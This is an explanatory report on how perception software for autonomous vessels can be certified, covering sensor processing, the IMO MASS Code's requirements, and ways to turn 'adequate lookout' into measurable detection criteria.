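# Certifying the robustness of perception software for autonomous vessels

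## What perception software does on a ship, and what it means to certify it

An autonomous vessel is a ship on which software does some of the bridge officers' work, including keeping watch. Perception software turns raw data from cameras, radar and other sensors into a list of the objects around the ship, with their positions, motions and types. A separate navigation system uses the list to keep clear of them. To certify perception software, a public authority or a technical body acting for one states in writing that the software, or the ship carrying it, meets a set of safety requirements in stated conditions of use, but does not guarantee that the software will detect every object.

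The duty to keep watch comes from COLREG, the 1972 international rules for preventing collisions at sea. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times, "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate" to the circumstances. The purpose, in the full wording given in Portreath Harbour's *Conduct of vessels in any condition of visibility*, is "a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision". The rule sets no detection range and no tolerable number of misses. Most legal writers accept that cameras and other technical means can satisfy it with nobody on the bridge. The hearing requirement is harder to meet because most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet interpret sound signals or a hail over VHF radio, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026). Rule 5 still remains the standard.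 The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026, and IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* includes compliance with COLREG among its provisions.

A coastal cargo ship making 12 knots may, for example, approach a drifting 6-metre wooden boat with two people fishing from it. The boat carries no AIS (Automatic Identification System, the radio broadcasts in which ships report their identity, position and course), and international rules do not require it on a private boat that small. Wood also reflects radar poorly, so the echo is weak. The ship covers a nautical mile in five minutes, so the navigation system has five minutes to assess the risk and turn if the software detects the boat at one mile, and 75 seconds if it detects the boat at a quarter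 of a mile.

### From sensor data to a list of objects

In *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) review how the sensors on such a ship differ in what they measure. Radar gives the bearing and distance of objects at long range, by day or night. Shipboard sets use either S-band, which works better in bad weather, or X-band, which resolves small targets better. An ordinary camera provides enough detail for software to identify objects, and an infrared camera detects heat, so it works in the dark. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, maps nearby surfaces to within a few centimetres and suits berthing. AIS works at long range in almost any weather, but it covers only vessels that transmit, and what they transmit may be false.

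AIS contributes nothing to detecting the wooden boat, and lidar contributes little because its useful range is usually 100 to 200 metres, or about half a minute's travel at best. The ship therefore has to rely mainly on radar and cameras.

The next step is detection. A detection is one sensor's report, at one moment, that an object is present. In radar it is an echo stronger than some threshold. In a camera image it is usually a box that a neural network, trained on labelled pictures, places around a patch of pixels. The boat can already be missed at this step, since a radar threshold high enough to suppress the echoes of waves may suppress the boat's echo as well. Cameras can detect what radar misses. Lloyd's Register, a British ship-certification body, tried a camera system made by the company Orca AI on a containership for five days in busy Mediterranean lanes, alongside radar, AIS and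 visual watchkeeping. The system picked up close-range targets with low signatures, according to Clean Shipping International's *LR Assesses AI as an Aid to Safety and Decarbonisation* (2026). One voyage shows that such detections happen, but it is far too little evidence to establish how often a small boat goes undetected.

Single detections are noisy, so the software strings them together into tracks. A track is the estimate of one object's position and motion, kept up over time from successive detections. For each new detection the software must decide whether it belongs to an existing track, and it faces the same question when two sensors each report an object that may be the same ship. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NavEYE*, describe a working shipboard system that answers it for AIS and radar in two moves. It first compares the two reports in latitude, longitude, speed and course,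 and divides each difference by the error typical of that quantity:

D² = (Δlat/σlat)² + (Δlon/σlon)² + (Δspeed/σspeed)² + (Δcourse/σcourse)²

Here Δ is the difference and σ its standard deviation. If speed has a standard deviation of half a knot, a difference of one knot adds 4 to the sum. Pairs whose distance D exceeds a fixed limit, called the gate, are excluded. The Hungarian algorithm then picks, from the remaining pairs, the one-to-one matching with the smallest total distance. Trackers commonly use a similar gate between a new detection and the predicted position of a track. Many also wait for several detections before starting a track, which makes it harder to track a boat whose echo appears on one radar sweep in three.

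The next step is sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one set of tracks. NavEYE weights AIS and radar according to distance. The error in an AIS position comes from satellite navigation and stays roughly constant, whereas radar error grows with range. A radar beam one degree wide spans about 16 metres at half a mile and about 97 metres at three miles. When one source drops out, NavEYE blends the old fused track into the remaining one over a short time so that the object does not appear to jump. It then matches the result to the camera detections by both bearing and distance, because two ships on nearly the same bearing are easy to confuse.

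This refinement does little for the wooden boat. With no AIS signal to weigh against the radar track, NavEYE passes the track through unchanged. If the radar has no track either, only the camera detection is left, and a single camera estimates distance poorly.

Classification identifies what each object is, which matters because duties under COLREG depend partly on the type of vessel, and because a drifting boat with people in it calls for a different response from a floating log. The finished list of objects goes to the navigation system. Murray, Rødseth and colleagues (2022), in *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships*, argue that each entry should include an estimate of its accuracy, so that the navigation system can determine whether the data are good enough to act on and alert a human operator on shore if they are not. They also consider perception more tractable than navigation, because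 its quality depends in principle only on sufficient sensor data and good enough algorithms, while the navigation system has to account for what the officer on the other ship will do.

### Robustness, accuracy and reliability

Robustness is the ability to keep required performance when conditions, inputs or components differ from the normal or expected. A system can have a high average score without being robust. Suppose a system encounters 1,000 objects and detects 990 of them in time. Its miss rate, the share of encounters in which it does not detect the object in time, is 1 per cent. But if 20 of the objects were small wooden boats at dusk, and all ten misses were among them, the miss rate for those boats is 50 per cent.

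Hardware reliability is another distinct property. A radar can run without a fault from one service to the next, with every component meeting its maker's specification, and still return no usable echo from the boat. The MASS Code therefore has separate principles for robustness, which concerns effective operation in adverse conditions, and reliability, which concerns performing the required functions until the next maintenance. Redundancy and cybersecurity also have their own principles. Robustness in the wide sense defined above includes parts of all of these, and it comes in four kinds.

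Robustness to bad conditions is the most familiar kind. Heavy rain clutters the radar picture and blurs the camera image at the same time, weakening both of the sensors that might have found a wooden boat. Robustness to failed or degraded sensors concerns the ship's own equipment. If salt dries on a camera window, for example, the software has to keep tracking objects by radar alone, or at least register that part of the horizon is no longer covered.

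Unfamiliar surroundings are harder to foresee. A detector trained on pictures from Norwegian fjords may fail to detect a brightly painted outrigger canoe off Java, even in perfect weather with every sensor working. Finally, an adversary may interfere deliberately. For example, someone ashore could broadcast AIS messages for a ship that does not exist, causing the cargo ship to turn towards the wooden boat to avoid it.

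The distinction affects what evidence developers can gather. They can record plenty of data in rain, and can switch off a camera to test the effect of losing it, but nobody can list all the objects missing from a training set. An attacker, unlike the weather, deliberately looks for weaknesses in the software.

### Who approves what

The developer builds and trains the software and holds most of the evidence about it, including the training data and the record of known failures. The shipowner decides where the ship trades and how people on board or ashore supervise it, which largely determines the conditions the software will operate in. The Administration, the government of the state whose flag the ship flies, decides whether to grant approval. Administrations often delegate technical work to a classification society, such as Lloyd's Register, which sets rules for ships and checks ships against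 them. The MASS Code adds the Submitter, which applies for approval and deals with the Administration throughout the process, but the Code doesn't specify which company takes this role.

Classification societies are writing much of the detail. The American Bureau of Shipping published dedicated requirements for unmanned surface vessels on 2 December 2026 (Schuler, *ABS Rolls Out Classification Requirements for Unmanned Surface Vessels*, 2026). The Korean Register is working with Singapore's defence technology agency on ways to verify AI-based observation systems (The Maritime Executive, *Who Rules the Future?*, 2026). In the same article, the Register's chief executive describes it as moving from technical gatekeeper to "proactive technical partner", which may speed up approvals but is a little awkward for a body that also has to judge the result.

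Classification societies approve products as well as ships, and the two are easy to confuse in a press release. The weakest form of approval is approval in principle, which means a society has found that a concept could meet its rules, usually before the detailed design is complete. *ST Engineering's AUTONOMAST Secures DNV Approval in Principle* (Ozberk, 2026) reported that the Norwegian society DNV gave this approval to a vessel autonomy kit from ST Engineering in November 2026.

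Type approval goes further and covers a finished product. DNV's *Type Approval Certificate* (2026), for example, covers a conventional propulsion and steering control system made by Kongsberg Maritime, though the product is unrelated to perception. DNV accepts the system for installation on every vessel it classes, but each delivery needs its own certification, with project documents and a factory test. The certificate names the basic software version, and DNV must approve major software changes before anyone installs them on board.

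The Japanese container ship Genbu received both kinds of approval in January 2026. The Japanese classification society ClassNK certified the ship for autonomous operation on 26 January. Two days later, the transport ministry certified its crewless navigation system under safety standards and inspection methods from 2024, according to The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships*. ClassNK's notation for Genbu, "AUTO-Nav2(All)", means the ship has an autonomous navigation system that the society has approved, according to Marine Link's *ClassNK Awards Autonomous Notation to Domestic Container Ship* (2026).

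On 31 March, Orca AI (2026) announced that ClassNK had granted a separate "technology qualification" to the perception capabilities Orca AI supplied to the same project. Three units with ordinary and thermal cameras cover the full circle around the ship. The company describes the qualification as confirmation that its system meets the performance requirements for autonomous navigation. The announcement gives no miss rate and no limits of weather or range, so outsiders cannot use it to judge how well the system would detect the wooden boat.

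Whether a perception product is adequate depends partly on the ship, so approving the product should not replace approving the ship. Cameras have a shorter horizon on a low mast than on a high one, and a deck crane may block part of their view. A ship that turns slowly needs to detect objects earlier. The MASS Code therefore applies its approval process to the whole ship and deals with individual systems during testing.

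### Why checking against a specification falls short

The older way of assuring safety-related equipment assumes that engineers can say in advance what each part should do. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) describes its best-known form, the international standard IEC 61508, whose process engineers often draw as a V. Down the left side, they analyse hazards and divide the safety requirements among systems and components. Greater risks require a higher "safety integrity level" and more evidence. Up the right side, engineers build the parts, then test and validate them against those requirements. This works well for steering control because an inspector can order ten degrees of rudder, measure the angle, and trace an error to a faulty part or a line of code.

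A learned detector breaks the chain on the left side. "Detect a 6-metre wooden boat at one mile in a moderate sea" is a good requirement for the whole system, but nobody can divide it into requirements for the pieces of a neural network. The developers supplied labelled pictures instead of writing down what a wooden boat looks like, and training adjusted a very large number of internal weights until the outputs fitted the labels. No particular weight represents wooden boats, so an inspector has nothing to check at component level.

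A network with frozen weights normally gives the same output each time for the same image. *Who Rules the Future?* is therefore only partly right to call AI "probabilistic" and traditional equipment deterministic, as writers on the subject often do. The difficulty is that the same image never occurs twice at sea, and correct answers on a thousand test images do not guarantee a correct answer on the next, in which the light is a little lower and the boat is seen end-on.

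Murray and colleagues point out that developers can measure performance within the range of the training data but may learn little from a fixed set of test cases about performance outside it. They consider a guarantee for all situations infeasible. They also note that performance changes over the life of the system, for instance after retraining, which raises the question of what an approval still covers. In 2022 they judged it unrealistic to certify a system that keeps learning in operation. That is a reason to freeze the software between approved versions, but the developer must then either seek new approvals for updates or accept a detector that becomes less suited to its surroundings as they change.

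The older standards remain useful. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, keeps the hazard analysis of IEC 61508 but changes the steps that follow. It sorts AI components by how far existing safety standards can cover them. Those standards can typically cover rule-based software that does not adapt in operation. Barker and colleagues place learned perception modules in the next class, where existing standards do not suffice but engineers can identify additional methods to cover what is missing. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is guidance and not yet a formal standard.

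Murray and colleagues propose a more practical approach, which is to restrict the situations that the software handles alone and have it call a human operator when its own uncertainty is high. This would help with a doubtful detection, such as a smudge that might be a boat or a wave, but much less with the wooden boat that no sensor has reported. That boat is not in the object list, so it has no uncertainty attached to it. Something else would have to trigger the call to the operator, such as a measurement that visibility has fallen below the limit for which the developer has evidence.

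## What the international code for autonomous ships requires

A government that has to approve an autonomous cargo ship can now work from the MASS Code, an international text that IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted as resolution MSC.595(111). The full text is in an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). Most of the Code's 24 chapters cover matters other than perception, such as fire, stability, cargo and control centres on shore. The clauses that bear directly on perception would fit on one page, and none contains a number.

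The Code applies to cargo ships covered by chapter I of SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, which broadly means those of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. It does not cover the Japanese container ship Genbu, which trades domestically. Warships and high-speed cargo craft are also excluded. The resolution invites governments to apply the Code to smaller autonomous ships "as far as practicable".

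The Code applies to each function separately, so having a crew on board does not exempt a ship. It defines an autonomous process as one that determines "control actions" without human intervention, and these include acquiring and analysing information as well as making decisions. Perception software can therefore count as an autonomous function even on a ship where an officer still decides when to turn.

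### Goals in place of specifications

Ship safety rules are traditionally prescriptive, meaning they fix a dimension, a material or a test. For example, at the same session the Committee adopted a revised test for lifeboat release mechanisms. The tester mounts the mechanism on a tensile testing device and raises the load to at least six times the maximum working load, and the mechanism passes if it holds. An inspector can apply that rule without having to work out what makes a lifeboat safe. But such a rule fits only the kind of equipment its drafters had in mind.

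Goal-based regulation fixes the result and leaves the means to the applicant. Part III of the Code does this in three layers. Each chapter has a goal, then functional requirements that a ship must meet to achieve the goal, and then, for many of these, "expected performances" that describe what meeting the requirement involves. The goal of the navigation chapter is simply to provide for safe navigation. Under it, clause 16.4.2 has the functional requirement that matters most for perception: the navigation system should "maintain adequate situational awareness". Three expected performances follow:

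- The system continuously monitors all information necessary for safe navigation, based on the ship's operational envelope (the stated capabilities and limits of the whole ship).
- It continuously analyses the current situation and predicts how it will develop.
- It provides a means of making the information and the analysis accessible "as necessary".

A ship satisfies the functional requirement if it meets all three expected performances. Alternatively, a reviewer can confirm parts of the design against existing IMO instruments and apply the expected performances only to the rest. A standard ship's radar could qualify under those instruments, but a learned camera detector would probably have to meet the expected performances.

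The Code lists technology neutrality among its principles, and one of its objectives is to avoid unintended barriers to new technology. Clause 16.4.2 accordingly does not mention cameras, radar or lidar. However, the Code supplements SOLAS, so a ship must still carry the navigation equipment that SOLAS prescribes unless its Administration grants an exemption or accepts an equivalent.

The Code's robustness clauses are in Part II, and they are less specific than anything in clause 16.4.2. The main volume of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* is therefore misleading about perception when it describes Parts I and II as prescriptive and only Part III as goal-based.

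### What "adequate" leaves open

"Adequate situational awareness" is about as specific as the "proper lookout" in COLREG Rule 5. Clause 16.4.2 gives no detection range, miss rate, false alarm rate or test method, and it doesn't list the objects that the ship must be able to detect.

The expected performance on monitoring comes closest to a test, but it is hard to apply in advance. A drifting wooden boat is clearly part of "all information necessary for safe navigation", so a system that fails to detect it has failed the requirement. However, the failure may go unnoticed until the ship hits the boat. Before approval, the wording would allow an assessor either to accept evidence that the cameras and radar run continuously and feed a tracker, or to demand measured miss rates for small craft at dusk.

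The Submitter and the Administration therefore have to set the numbers themselves. Under clause 6.2, they agree on evaluation criteria and a plan for assessing the ship against them. They derive the criteria from the Code's principles and functional requirements, together with a risk assessment. For example, the Submitter might propose that the software detect a 6-metre wooden boat at one mile in a stated share of encounters, and the Administration would accept, tighten or reject that figure.

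There are decent reasons for leaving the figure out of an international code. Five minutes' warning requires a range of one nautical mile at 12 knots but nearly 1.7 nautical miles at 20 knots, so no single range suits every ship. Any figure set in 2026 would also have been based on very little operating experience.

The drawback is that the applicant, who usually knows far more about the software than the government does, proposes the standard by which the government will judge it. According to IMO, some delegations at the May session pointed out that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee such ships. Two Administrations could also accept different miss rates for identical software. The Code reduces this problem a little, because a ship's certificate lapses when the ship moves to another flag and the new Administration must then satisfy itself again.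 But an owner can still choose a lenient flag in the first place.

### Robustness, limits and explanations

Clause 9.3 requires systems to be robust and able to "operate effectively under adverse conditions", including diverse maritime environments. On its own this is little more than an aspiration, but it gains some force from the chapter on risk assessment, which requires safeguards to account for single failures and for foreseeable events that impair several systems at once. Heavy rain, for example, impairs both radar and cameras, so a developer who presents the camera as the backup for the radar would have to show that the camera still works in heavy rain.

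Clause 10.6 requires software to show consistent, stable and resilient performance "in a variety of circumstances", with its robustness tested and assured over the whole life cycle "within that domain of use". Test results from before the ship's first voyage are therefore not enough. The developer has to prove robustness only within the declared domain of use. If it declares that the software works only in daylight and in visibility above two miles, it does not have to provide evidence about fog at night. This is a legitimate way to get a system approved, but the ship will then need people to keep the lookout more often.

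The software chapter also lists standards that can help show compliance. These include IEC 61508 but not ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI components.

Under clause 8.3.2.2, a system should be able to detect whether its current state of operation meets its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which it is designed to work. The ODD covers internal faults as well as the weather. If salt obscures a camera lens, the perception system may leave its ODD, which the Code classes as a degraded state. The ship can continue if the ship as a whole remains within its operational envelope, perhaps because radar is sufficient at reduced speed. Otherwise it must enter a predefined fallback state. The crew or remote operators should also receive an alert when a critical system exceeds its ODD or is about to.

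This clause gives the people in the wooden boat more practical protection than any other clause on perception, because a visibility reading below the approved limit can trigger the response even if no sensor has detected them. It works less well for unfamiliar surroundings. Software can compare measured visibility or wave height with a stored limit, but it has no similar measurement for a type of boat that was missing from its training data. The Code lets the developer choose the monitoring method.

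The applicant also proposes the limits. The Code's template for the concept of operations, the document that describes how the ship will work, suggests limits on visibility, sea state and daylight. Its example limit for traffic density is no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles, and the adopted text does not replace the "X" with a number.

Clause 10.4 could cause the most trouble for neural networks. Its opening sentence requires software to be transparent and explainable "for all decision-making processes". A strict reading would require a reason for every detection and every miss, which developers of learned detectors can't reliably give. The next sentence is milder and says the purpose is to ensure that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. A developer could meet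 that by opening its training data, labelling rules and test records to inspection.

The milder reading is more plausible, because the strict one would exclude most modern camera detectors from a code that is presented as technology neutral. The text is ambiguous, though, and an Administration could require more.

A related clause requires the ship to keep logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct its operations and automated decisions. If the ship failed to detect the wooden boat and hit it, a log of the object list alone would not show the boat. Investigators would also need the radar and camera recordings, so it would be sensible for an Administration to ask for them when it agrees the logging arrangements.

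### The safety "expected of a conventional ship"

The Code's basic criterion for approval is a level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship". This comparison comes from IMO's *Guidelines for the approval of alternatives and equivalents* (2013), also known as MSC.1/Circ.1455, whose main principles the MASS Code adopts. The Maritime Safety Committee approved the guidelines in June 2013 to give Administrations a consistent way to assess designs that depart from the ordinary rules. The guidelines start from the observation that prescriptive rules can restrain innovation, and they offer designers a predictable approval process based on risk assessment. Outside autonomous shipping, the Danish Maritime Authority's *DMA RO Circular no 30* requires their use for alternative energy sources on Danish ships where few or no design rules exist.

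Equivalence is easiest to judge when the ordinary rule describes what the new design replaces. An applicant replacing a diesel generator with batteries, for example, can start from the existing requirements for emergency power. For a system that replaces a lookout, the only references are Rule 5 and human performance, and the Code gives no figure for how often an officer on watch fails to see a small wooden boat.

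It is also unclear which conventional ship should serve as the comparison. A well-run ship with a rested officer and a separate lookout detects more than a ship with a single tired officer. The word "expected" suggests the well-run ship, since a regulator expects ships to comply with the rules, including those on rest and watchkeeping. An applicant might argue for the average ship instead, which would be an easier standard to meet.

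The criterion refers to the safety of the ship, and the Code allows the risk assessment to cover the ship as a whole, its individual functions, or both. A whole-ship assessment could let an applicant offset a higher miss rate for small boats against fewer groundings caused by fatigue. People in small boats would then bear more of the risk, even though the total might fall.

The clause that introduces the risk assessment makes this worse, because it lists risks to persons on board, the environment and the ship itself, but not to people in other vessels. Other clauses do cover human life and other ships, so the omission is probably a drafting mistake. An Administration would still do well to require a separate assessment for small craft.

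### From first design to final approval

The approval process has five steps: preliminary design development, preliminary design approval, testing, final approval and operation. Some steps can run at the same time, and the Administration may accept a different process.

During preliminary design, the Submitter provides the concept of operations, a high-level risk assessment and a draft "approval basis", the document that records what the ship will have to demonstrate. Preliminary approval requires much more, including a full risk assessment, a division of tasks between people and software, and a list of departures from existing rules. By the end of this step, the design should be clear enough for the parties to set performance criteria that tests can verify. This is the natural point to include figures on detection, because an Administration will have trouble introducing them once testing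 has begun.

The last document needed for preliminary approval is the verification and validation plan. Verification checks the ship and its systems against technical requirements at a given stage of development, while validation tests whether they are effective and safe in real operation. The left column below paraphrases what the plan must take into account, and the right column applies each item to the cargo ship with examples that are not part of the Code.

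| Required in the plan | Example for perception software |
|---|---|
| High-risk functions and components | Detecting small craft that carry no AIS |
| Boundary conditions, safety requirements and constraints | Performance at the lowest visibility in the ODD |
| Cybersecurity features that protect critical components | Protection of the link between the cameras and the fusion computer |
| Incorrect or unexpected inputs, sequences and timing | AIS messages from a ship that does not exist, or radar data that arrive late |
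| Reactions to faults and failures | A camera that freezes on its last image |
| Fail-safe modes and fallback states | Slowing down and calling an operator in fog |
| Operational procedures for the tests | Rules on who can take control during a trial |
| Avoidance of new hazards during testing | Use of an unoccupied target boat |

The list covers the ways perception can go wrong quite well. The item on incorrect inputs is especially useful because someone can broadcast false AIS messages without gaining access to the ship's computers, so a plan limited to unauthorised access would miss them. But the list does not require a minimum number of encounters, so a plan could address every item with one demonstration each and still provide almost no information about the miss rate.

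During the testing step, the Submitter sends the Administration each test procedure in advance and a report afterwards that links the results to the plan. The Code recommends model tests or simulations before the full-scale test. Simulation can form part of the evidence but "should not replace full-scale testing", which rules out approval based on simulated encounters alone. The Code does not specify how much testing must happen at sea, and approaching a real boat twice in good weather would arguably satisfy the wording.

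Full-scale testing means sending the ship to sea before anyone has shown that it is safe. The Code allows this under a provisional certificate, which an Administration may issue after the individual systems have passed their tests and it has accepted any simulation results. The certificate limits the trials to a stated period and area. During that period, the ship should have extra safeguards, such as a different mode of operation from the final design. Keeping an officer on the bridge would be an obvious way to do this.

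Before adoption, IMO noted that it was unclear whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue these certificates. The adopted text gives the task to the Administration, and therefore to the flag state, but does not settle whether a coastal state must agree to trials in its waters.

For final approval, the Submitter summarises why the ship is equivalent to a conventional one and declares that it complies with the approval basis. The model certificate states that the ship's autonomous functions "have been demonstrated to be safe", and an attached record lists the ship's environmental, geographical and operational limits. Neither form has a field for a detection range or a miss rate, so a port official cannot tell from them how well the ship detects boats within those limits.

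Surveys continue once the ship is in operation, and if the approved concept changes, the Submitter must repeat the relevant part of the risk assessment. A software update that could affect "compatibility, security and stability" may also lead to an additional survey. A retrained detector could miss more boats than the old version without affecting any of these. An Administration that wants new detection tests would therefore do better to rely on clause 10.6, which requires robustness to be assured throughout the software's life.

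### From a voluntary code to a binding one

The voluntary Code took effect on 1 July 2026, and its provisions use "should" where a binding rule would use "shall". IMO (2026) plans to start developing a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 through a new chapter of SOLAS. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The Code's working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, accepting that it might have to revisit the date.

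Governments and industry are to report how the voluntary Code works in practice during an "experience-building phase" between the two versions. The Committee agreed in May to establish this phase, but the working group ran out of time to discuss how it should operate. That discussion passed to the Committee's next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). As of 5 December, the Committee has therefore not decided how the phase will operate.

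The draft instructions for the December working group include a reporting template, with the data fields needed for later analysis, and specifications for a shared data repository. Japan has already proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry association One Sea has called for standardised data collection. The choice of fields will matter for perception because, if ships report only accidents and general impressions, the drafters of the mandatory code will have little basis for defining "adequate" more precisely. They would need counts of encounters and late detections, with the visibility and sea state at the time.

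## Turning "adequate lookout" into measurable requirements

The Submitter and the Administration need a testable figure for "adequate". They can calculate how early the ship has to detect an object to avoid it, or measure how well human lookouts perform and require the software to do as well. The two methods can lead to different requirements for detecting the same wooden boat.

### Working back from the manoeuvre

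The calculation starts with a time budget. After the first detection, the software has to confirm that the object is real and estimate its motion. The navigation system then has to choose an action, and the ship has to turn far enough to pass clear. The required detection range is the total time multiplied by the speed at which the two vessels approach each other:

R = (v_ship + v_boat) × (t_confirm + t_decide + t_turn)

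The formula assumes that the vessels meet head-on, which is the worst case for a given pair of speeds, and that neither changes course or speed before the ship begins to turn.

Existing radar rules suggest a value for the first of these times. Under IMO's 2004 resolution *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment*, a radar's automatic tracking should show the trend of a target's motion within one minute of acquiring it and predict the motion within three minutes. If the cargo ship's software also takes three minutes, a total of 300 seconds leaves 120 seconds for deciding and turning. The 300 seconds is an assumption, which the owner of a real ship would replace with measured turning data.

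For the drifting boat, this gives the one nautical mile used so far. If the two people instead start an outboard motor and head towards the ship at 10 knots, the closing speed rises to 22 knots (11.3 metres per second) and the required range to 3.4 km. If the boat and its occupants rise 1.5 metres above the water, they span about 1.5 arcminutes at that distance (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view averages 32 pixels per degree, so the boat is less than one pixel high. The table repeats the calculation for three boat speeds.

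| Boat's speed towards the ship | Closing speed | Range needed for 300 seconds | Angular height of the boat | Height in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | 12 knots | 1.9 km | 2.8 arcminutes | 1.5 pixels |
| 10 knots | 22 knots | 3.4 km | 1.5 arcminutes | 0.8 pixels |
| 25 knots | 37 knots | 5.7 km | 0.9 arcminutes | 0.5 pixels |

One or two pixels are too few for most detectors. Neural networks usually shrink the image in several steps, which Liu and colleagues note can weaken or remove small objects. In *The Bridge Zero concept and the lookout requirements*, Tervo and Lehtovaara of ABB, a company that sells autonomous navigation systems, adopt a criterion from a standard for security cameras that requires an object to cover at least 12.5 pixels in its smallest dimension. For the approaching boat at 3.4 km, that means narrowing the camera's view from 60 degrees to just under 4.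 Covering the 120 degrees ahead of the ship would then take 31 cameras.

This rules out a single wide-angle camera as the only means of detecting the boat, but the ship could still pass using other sensors. For example, radar might detect the boat first and direct a zoom camera towards it. The requirement should therefore apply to the final list of detected objects, so that the developer can choose which sensor supplies each entry.

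The manoeuvre calculation covers only objects the ship might hit, but a lookout's duties under the international watchkeeping rules also include detecting shipwrecked people, ships in distress and debris. A swimmer half a mile off to one side is not at risk of collision, so the calculation gives no range at which the software has to detect them. Human performance is the more natural reference for this part of the job.

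### What a human lookout can see

Tervo and Lehtovaara assume that a person can distinguish an object that fills one arcminute, which would let a lookout see the 1.5-metre-high boat at 5.2 km. According to Maritime Professional, however, the minimum eyesight requirement for deck officers corresponds to two arcminutes, which halves the distance to 2.6 km. A lookout with good eyes could therefore meet the 3.4 km from the manoeuvre calculation, but one who only just passed the eyesight test would see the boat with about 228 seconds left instead of 300.

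Both figures are for the naked eye in clear air. Binoculars extend the range, but only in the direction the lookout points them.

The curvature of the Earth sets another limit. In kilometres, with both heights in metres, the greatest distance at which an observer can see the top of an object is roughly:

d = 3.57 × (√h_observer + √h_object)

The horizon hides a boat 1.5 metres high from a camera 10 metres above the water only beyond 15.7 km, so it is irrelevant here. It matters for large ships, which are big enough to see from much further away. Visibility is a more serious constraint. When mist reduces it to one nautical mile, neither eyes nor ordinary cameras can give 300 seconds' warning of a boat approaching at 10 knots unless the ship slows to 2 knots.

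ABB tested a zoom camera with a 2.3-degree view on a stationary vessel near Helsinki, in clear weather and light wind. A pleasure boat 7 metres long and 1.5 metres high was still detectable at 6.8 km, beyond the 5.7 km that the pixel criterion predicts and the 5.2 km for the eye. This is good evidence that a camera can match the resolution of human eyesight, but weak evidence about keeping a lookout, because the test crew had steered the boat to a known position and a 2.3-degree view covers less than one per cent of the horizon.

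### The Danish comparison

Eyesight sets only an upper limit on what a lookout notices, because the lookout also has to look in the right direction at the right time. Blanke, Hansen and colleagues (2019) measured where navigators looked. They prepared their study, *Electronic Outlook*, for the Danish Maritime Authority when authorities were considering whether to allow a temporarily unattended bridge.

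In the summer of 2018, navigators on Danish ferries wore eye-tracking glasses. Researchers counted a fixation whenever a navigator's gaze rested on an object for at least 100 milliseconds. Cameras filmed the view ahead at the same time, and the researchers later ran a neural network on the colour images. For each object, they subtracted the time when the network first detected and classified it from the time of the navigator's first fixation.

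The network detected objects an average of 24 seconds before the navigator, with a lead of 30 seconds for ships and 11 seconds for buoys. One reason is that software processes the whole image at once, while a person looks at one thing after another. The differences varied widely, with a standard deviation of 41 seconds. If they follow the normal curve that the researchers fitted to them, the navigator was first for roughly 28 per cent of the objects.

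The 24-second average includes only objects that both the navigator and the network noticed, so it measures how early they noticed objects and doesn't account for those that either missed. A fixation is also an imperfect sign of awareness. The navigator may already have known about a ship from the radar, and the glasses could not show which objects on the radar screen had caught their attention. The navigator may also have looked at a familiar buoy later because it posed no danger. The glasses worked only in daylight, and the ferries sailed in coastal waters.

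A separate test on 111 labelled images, with no human comparison, did count the network's misses. The network found all 47 nearby buoys and all 83 nearby ships. Of 82 distant buoys, it identified 27 correctly, mistook one for a ship and missed 54. For distant ships, the text gives a detection rate of about two thirds, which contradicts the table's 51 detections and no misses. The network also reported 40 objects that did not exist, mostly because it mistook clouds or distant land for ships. The researchers classed objects as near or far by judgement, not by measured distance.

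Blanke and colleagues considered detection satisfactory once an object covered 400 to 500 pixels in total. With the 60-degree camera from the earlier calculation, a 6-metre boat seen from the side doesn't cover 400 pixels until it is about 275 metres away, a distance the ship travels in 45 seconds. That threshold comes from one network trained on a few hundred images, and current detectors should do considerably better.

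Developers often summarise a detector's quality as "mean average precision", a score that combines missed objects, false detections and the accuracy of the outlines. In the conference version, *Outlook for Navigation*, Blanke, Hansen and colleagues (2019) report that their network scored 62.7 per cent. They found the score of little use for navigation, because safety requires detecting every object that might present a risk. They counted hits, misses and false detections instead, and a regulator should ask for the same.

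Newer trials have done little to replace the Danish figures. Splash247's *AI watchkeeper put through paces in Mediterranean trial* reports that the Lloyd's Register test of Orca AI's system covered 828 nautical miles and included the Strait of Messina, but gives no miss rate for the system or the human watchkeepers. Schmid, Portier and Herrmann, in *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors*, compare performance in field trials in the German Bight with the products' technical specifications. This helps check manufacturers' claims but doesn't show how a lookout would have performed.

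### Which lookout to use as the yardstick

The MASS Code's comparison with a conventional ship needs a defined human lookout as its baseline. The Danish study refers to "the average human outlook", and that average includes people at the end of a long night watch. Regulators know that watchkeepers are not always alert. Ships carry a bridge alarm that sounds when the officer stops responding, and IMarEST (2025), the professional body for marine engineers, reports a safety consultant's suggestion that the alarm should switch on automatically whenever a ship leaves port.

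The Code's wording suggests that the standard of comparison is a well-run ship, and therefore an alert lookout. An applicant can still claim credit for software that doesn't get tired, but that claim belongs in the risk assessment for the whole ship.

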